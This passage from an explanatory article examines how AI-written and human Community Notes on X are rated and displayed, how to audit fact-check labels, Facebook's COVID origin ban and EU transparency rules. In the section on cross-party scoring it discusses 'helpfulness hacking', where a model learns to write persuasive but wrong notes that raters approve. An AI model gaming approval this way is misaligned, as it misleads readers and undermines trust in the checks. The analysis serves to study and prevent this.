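Even so, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. One reason is that the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write at any time. On posts with both types of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes received 22. When a note has few ratings, the scoring penalty keeps its helpfulness term close to zero, even if most raters like it.

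To reduce this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. They also compared notes written within an hour of each other. X displayed 21.6% of these AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, so the gap shrank from five points to about one. This suggests that timing explains much of the original gap, but only 12% of the AI notes had a human note that close in time, and the posts with such pairs may not be typical.

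The AI's advantage among raters is also less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers compared platform scores for pairs of notes on the same post, the AI note won 52.3% of the time, but only 46.4% when they gave each post equal weight. People who had rated both notes in a pair gave them the same rating 71% of the time. Raters probably thought the AI notes were about as helpful as human ones, and perhaps slightly more so.

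Raters can attach reasons to their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes, and called them argumentative or biased less often. When they rated a note unfavourably, they called it unnecessary 37% of the time for AI notes and 26% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that the AI often took jokes or opinions literally, the sort of misreading that is hardest to prevent with a written rule. Raters called notes incorrect in about the same share of unfavourable ratings, 24% for AI notes and 23% for human ones.

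### The platform's own figures

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026) describes Community Writer, a much larger AI writer that X's team runs. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so the paper is the platform's own account. It reports that in June 2026 Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using 22% of all ratings.

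The Community Writer was also usually early, with the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. Its success fits Li and Bakker's explanation that late notes are at a disadvantage, although the two systems differ in many other ways. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for differences in the posts available to each AI writer, so their comparisons don't show which writes better notes.

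The paper is most useful to an auditor for its description of how the Community Writer selects notes to publish. X trained one of its two writing models on what people had found helpful. Each model drafts up to three notes, and another program picks the one most likely to appeal to raters. Further programs discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and a last one deletes published notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. One filter compares images in the post with the cited sources, but most of the process selects for raters' approval.

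### Why approval from both sides is not accuracy

A system that selects notes by raters' approval will produce accurate notes only if raters can recognise them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of them from X, warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write neutral-sounding, persuasive notes that are wrong. For example, if 10% of an AI's notes were wrong, and raters approved 30% of the accurate notes but 50% of the more persuasive wrong ones, wrong notes would make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.27) = 16% of the displayed notes, compared with 10% if X chose notes at random.

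The original evaluation would not have detected this problem. Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if readers became less likely to agree with the post, so a persuasive false note about a true post would also count as informative.

Both sides can also share a mistake. If Democrats and Republicans both rely on a crime figure that the FBI has since revised, they may both approve a note that repeats it. The model would attribute their approval to the note's helpfulness, because differences in viewpoint don't explain it. Adding more raters would not help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person.

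A true note may also never win over both sides. Note A in the example could fail because it embarrasses the right. A note that succeeds can later lose its status, since the program updates scores as ratings arrive (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note refuting a baseless story that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. The note was rated helpful after about three hours. The operator of a Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal was responsible, but the reporters found at least twenty similar ones.

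Only 10.9% of proposed notes become visible, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. Many of the hidden notes may be poor or unnecessary, so the hidden share isn't the method's error rate. But nobody can tell from the status alone whether a hidden note is wrong, unpopular with one side or short of ratings.

### The case for cross-party scoring

Defenders reply that Community Notes has to decide what to display, and that a note is of little use if the people it should inform dismiss it. Li and colleagues argue that trust in the system comes from the diversity of the people who evaluate the notes. Wojcik and colleagues chose to withhold some good notes in order to display fewer bad ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out that a majority vote, the obvious alternative, could let a partisan bloc promote or suppress notes.

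They can also point to research cited by Miller and colleagues. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the Covid vaccine notes they examined were entirely accurate, and Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Outsiders can test such claims because X publishes its scoring program and data. Commenters noted this advantage in submissions on Community Notes to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

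The accuracy figure is the best of this evidence, and it suggests that notes can be both approved and accurate. But it comes from a 2024 study, before X allowed AI to write notes, and covers a medical subject with plenty of authoritative sources. It doesn't show that approved notes are still accurate when a program optimises them for approval.

Defenders of requiring agreement from both sides have a good case when the task is choosing what to show millions of people. An audit, however, estimates how often labels are wrong. If auditors counted every label without agreement from both sides as an error, they would mark correct labels on divisive claims as wrong. Leaving those labels out would remove the contested claims the audit was meant to study.

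### Setting up the panel

An auditor can use agreement between parties to decide what to examine next, and leave the correct label to the evidence.

| Majority of A's supporters | Majority of B's supporters | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the label | Accept the label | Check a random sample against the evidence, in case both sides share an error |
| Reject the label | Reject the label | Confirm the error from the evidence |
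| Accept | Reject, or the reverse | Compare how each side read the claim and which findings it used |

In the last row, the usual steps for sorting a disagreement apply, and the number of votes on each side doesn't affect the result.

The auditor should ask people about their politics before they see any claims, then assign the claims at random. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which contributors who chose what to rate tended to pick content from the opposing side. The groups should match the dispute. Party is a sensible division for a claim about a president, but trust in health authorities may matter more for a claim about vaccines. A single left-right scale or a panel with only two groups can miss such divisions.

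Known-answer items should come in mirrored pairs, such as an exaggerated unemployment figure from each party. They should include correct labels that are unfavorable to each side and wrong labels that favor it. The auditor can then measure how often each political group on the panel rejects correct labels and how often it accepts wrong ones, and correct for both.

A divided panel takes a lot of time if its members look at evidence instead of headlines. At three minutes per judgement, ten people would need a total of 150 hours to judge 300 labels. If a pilot shows that the parties differ mainly on certain topics, and those topics account for 60 of the labels, the full panel could judge only those 60, which would take 30 hours in total. Two auditors, one from each side, could judge the rest and refer any label they disagree about to the full panel.

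## Recording results and correcting labels

An outsider who doubts an audit should be able to repeat it. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), sets the same standard for professional fact-checks, except where naming a source would put that person at risk. Fact-checkers must also present the relevant evidence for and against the claim.

An audit record needs to preserve what each linked page showed on the day of the check, because publishers sometimes revise their figures, as the FBI did. The links that the code calls for don't do this. The record also needs to include which reading of the claim was judged and what evidence would change the verdict, neither of which the code requires.

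Take the earlier example of the mayor whose plan to close a maternity ward in June depends on a grant. If a machine labels the closure as supported, the record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim as published | A post of 3 March, with its address and an archived copy |
| Claim as judged | The ward will stop admitting patients by 30 June this year |
| Cut-off date for evidence | 10 March |
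| Machine's answer | "Supported", with the version of the system, the date of the run and the pages it cited |
| Sources | The full recording of the mayor's speech and the draft budget, with archived copies, access dates and the exact minute or page |
| Rubric answers | Every item for each source, from each auditor, including answers they later changed |
| Auditor 1's labels | "Not enough evidence" before and after seeing the machine's case |
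| Auditor 2's labels | "Supported" at first, then "not enough evidence" after hearing the mayor's condition |
| What would change the label | Refusal of the grant would point to "supported", and its award to "refuted" |

Kekatos and colleagues call this kind of document a warrant, a statement of what a check established and on what grounds, which someone can examine separately from the verdict. They also point out that a replicable check isn't necessarily sound. Two people can follow the same record and repeat the same bad inference.

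Some systems now produce part of the record. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the model returns its verdict with the passages it cites, the side each passage takes and the share of the claim that the evidence covers. If these don't support a firm verdict, the system changes it to "not enough information". An auditor should save both verdicts, because the final one doesn't show whether the model lacked evidence or the system overruled it. The auditor also has to read the passages, because the model itself judged which side they take and how much of the claim they cover.

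### A model report

The published summary of an audit can fit in one paragraph. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The system assigned 12,000 labels in March 2026. Two auditors checked a random sample of 400 against evidence published by 31 March and excluded none. Before seeing the system's labels, they chose the same label for 332 claims (83%, kappa 0.75). After seeing its evidence and arguments, both auditors considered 28 of its labels wrong, and at least one considered 46 wrong. A third auditor settled the 18 claims on which they disagreed, which left 36 errors, or 9.0% (95% interval 6.2% to 11.8%). The system was wrong on 10 of 200 "supported" labels (5%), 12 of 120 "refuted" labels (10%) and 14 of 80 "not enough evidence" labels (17.5%). The auditors left 48 claims (12%) contested. The system's label fitted a defensible reading of 43 of these, and the other five are among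 the 36 errors. Without the contested claims, the error rate is 31 of 352, or 8.8%.

The counts let readers apply a different rule. A reader who thinks the machine should have recognised every contested claim would add the 43 contested claims to the 36 errors, which raises the error rate from 9% to about 20% (79 of 400). In this example, the treatment of contested claims therefore matters more than sampling error, which is 2.8 points either way. The interval also leaves out the auditors' own mistakes, so if the audit included known-answer items, the report should add the error rate corrected for those mistakes.

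### When to reopen a label

New evidence can make a label wrong even if it was right when the auditors assigned it. If the government refuses the grant on 2 April, after the cut-off date, the label on the maternity ward claim should change to "supported", but the auditors made no error in March. If the government had announced the refusal on 8 March, before the cut-off date, and the auditors missed it, the audit should count that as an error.

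The fact-checkers' code deals mainly with errors. Organisations must publish a policy on mistakes that change a conclusion and should make sure, as far as possible, that people who saw the original also see the correction. The newer wording in IFCN's *The full text of the five key principles* (2025) also refers to mistakes. An audit also needs a rule for updates.

| Reason to reopen | What to recheck |
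|---|---|
| New evidence | Labels whose records name this kind of evidence as something that would change them |
| Revised data | Every label that relied on the earlier edition |
| A successful challenge | The disputed step, and other labels that depend on the same reading or source |
| A changed model | The labels that the new version would change |

Not every challenge should succeed or get a reply, and the code allows fact-checkers to leave some complaints unanswered. There is still no agreed criterion for correcting a label, but Kekatos and colleagues suggest starting from credibility-limited revision, a branch of logic in which new information changes a belief only if it is credible enough. A practical version is to require challengers to name a source, a reading of the claim or a rubric answer that would change the label if they are right. An auditor who did not make the original decision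 should then judge the challenge.

The share of challenges that succeed is not an error rate, because people mostly challenge labels they dislike.

A new model doesn't require a completely new audit of the old claims. Suppose it changes 600 of the 12,000 labels. The auditors draw 120 of the 600 at random and judge each claim without knowing which label is new. They find the old label wrong in 60 cases and the new one wrong in 36. The new error rate is then:

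9% + (36 − 60) / 120 × 600 / 12,000 = 8%

This estimate applies only to the same claims and cut-off date, so claims that arrive later need a fresh sample. The reference labels can also change, as they did over *DeepFact*'s rounds of auditing, so every published score should include the label version used.

### Facebook's rule on man-made COVID-19

In 2021, Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, then lifted the ban 107 days later. Before the ban, Facebook had been more lenient, leaving theories about the virus's origin to its fact-checking partners. *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020) described these theories as claims that don't directly result in physical harm.

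On 8 February 2021, in an addition to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), Facebook announced that it would remove posts saying that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It could also remove accounts that repeatedly shared banned claims. In a statement reproduced by Brief19 (2021), Facebook explained that several of its fact-checking partners had debunked the claim. It lifted the ban on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) linked the timing to President Biden's order to investigate the virus's origin.

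Facebook cited ongoing investigations, not a finding that the virus was man-made, so its reversal doesn't show that the claim was true. The wording also matters. If a natural virus escaped from a laboratory, "it came from a lab" would be true and "it is man-made" would be false. An audit record that stated the exact claim being judged would have kept these two claims separate.

A dated, provisional label might have read: "As of 8 February 2021, fact-checkers have found no good evidence for this claim. We will review this label if a new official investigation opens." Facebook already labeled posts with false claims that its removal rules didn't cover and showed them to fewer people, instead of deleting them. With a provisional label, the posts would have stayed up, and in May the company could have changed the wording on all of them. Restoring a deleted post months later doesn't make up for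 the audience it missed while it was down.

The label would not have made the fact-checkers' verdict more accurate, and it would have left more copies of a possibly false claim in circulation. Uncertain wording can also raise belief in false claims, as ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts did with false headlines. Facebook reported that 95% of the time, people who saw its warnings in March 2020 did not go on to view the content, but it gave no comparison with posts that had no warning.

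The need for stronger action in a pandemic is a good argument for removing a post that tells people to drink bleach, but a much weaker one for banning a claim about the virus's origin. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* later called the company's COVID-19 policies "extraordinary measures", and said Meta removes claims that health authorities consider false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Facebook had put the origin claim in the less harmful group a year before the ban. By February 2021 its stated aim was to reduce vaccine hesitancy, which is only indirectly related to the virus's origin.

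A correction also has to reach every copy of a label. In April 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on around 7,500 fact-checking articles, an average of roughly 6,700 warnings per article. Software that detects similar posts helps apply one verdict to many of them. The record should therefore list everywhere a label was applied.

### How X revises its collaborative notes

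X began using Collaborative Notes in February 2026. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the scoring program needs at least five ratings before it can give the note a status. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes that X had produced by 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

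Before replacing a version, the system checks whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions and whether the new text would differ enough from the old. It replaces notes rated not helpful fairly readily, but needs a very strong reason to replace a note rated helpful unless it finds the note inaccurate. The status locks after two weeks without changes.

Locking a settled note after two weeks protects it from late voting campaigns, but two weeks is short compared with the 107 days before Facebook's reversal or the 11 months before the FBI's revision. An auditor could bar further votes on a settled label but let new evidence reopen it.

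Revision improved the notes' ratings on average between first draft and final version, though many notes got worse along the way. Grok adopted about 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. But in the 285 revisions De and colleagues could analyse, suggestions with links or other checkable content did not lead to significantly larger improvements in ratings. Raters may therefore not be rewarding better evidence.

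Only 40.9% of people who rated the first version of a note also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. De and colleagues suggest using the people who rated several versions to estimate how everyone else would have responded to the change. In an audit, at least one of the original auditors and someone who hasn't seen the old label should judge the corrected one.

The shortage of raters also limits how many notes readers see. The median collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for human notes. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes. Collaborative notes may still be useful, because 76.5% of the posts that had one had no other proposed note.

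### What EU law requires platforms to publish

The Council of the EU's final text of the Digital Services Act requires online services, except those run by small companies, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It must also state how many decisions the company reversed after complaints. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

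Whether this covers fact-check labels depends on what the platform does with them. The Act defines content moderation as activities aimed "in particular" at illegal content or content that breaks the platform's terms. Its examples include demotion and removal, but not labels.

- If software demotes a post because the platform's terms prohibit false claims of that kind, the reporting duty applies. The person who posted it is also entitled to reasons and can complain, and software alone may not decide the complaint.
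- If the platform only adds a warning, the position is less clear. The definition is broad enough to include some warnings, but the rules on reasons and complaints list only restrictions, such as reduced visibility or a suspended account.
- A chatbot's answer to "is this true?" probably falls outside these rules, since it does not restrict the post.

The Act also requires independent audits of very large platforms, but Kekatos and colleagues note that it doesn't name fact-checking systems.

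Even where the reporting duty applies, the published figures may reveal little. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the everyday term "accuracy" is vague. The Act's articles on reporting also don't specify who decides which moderation decisions were correct.

According to the European Commission, companies have had to use common templates since July 2025, and the first reports in this format appeared in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined these reports from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language.

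Accuracy alone is a poor measure. For content posted by users, YouTube reported overall figures of 98.9% accuracy, 86% precision and 0.15% recall. If all three figures describe the same items, about 1,080 in every 100,000 broke the rules, the software caught about two of them, and a program that never flagged anything would also be 98.9% accurate.
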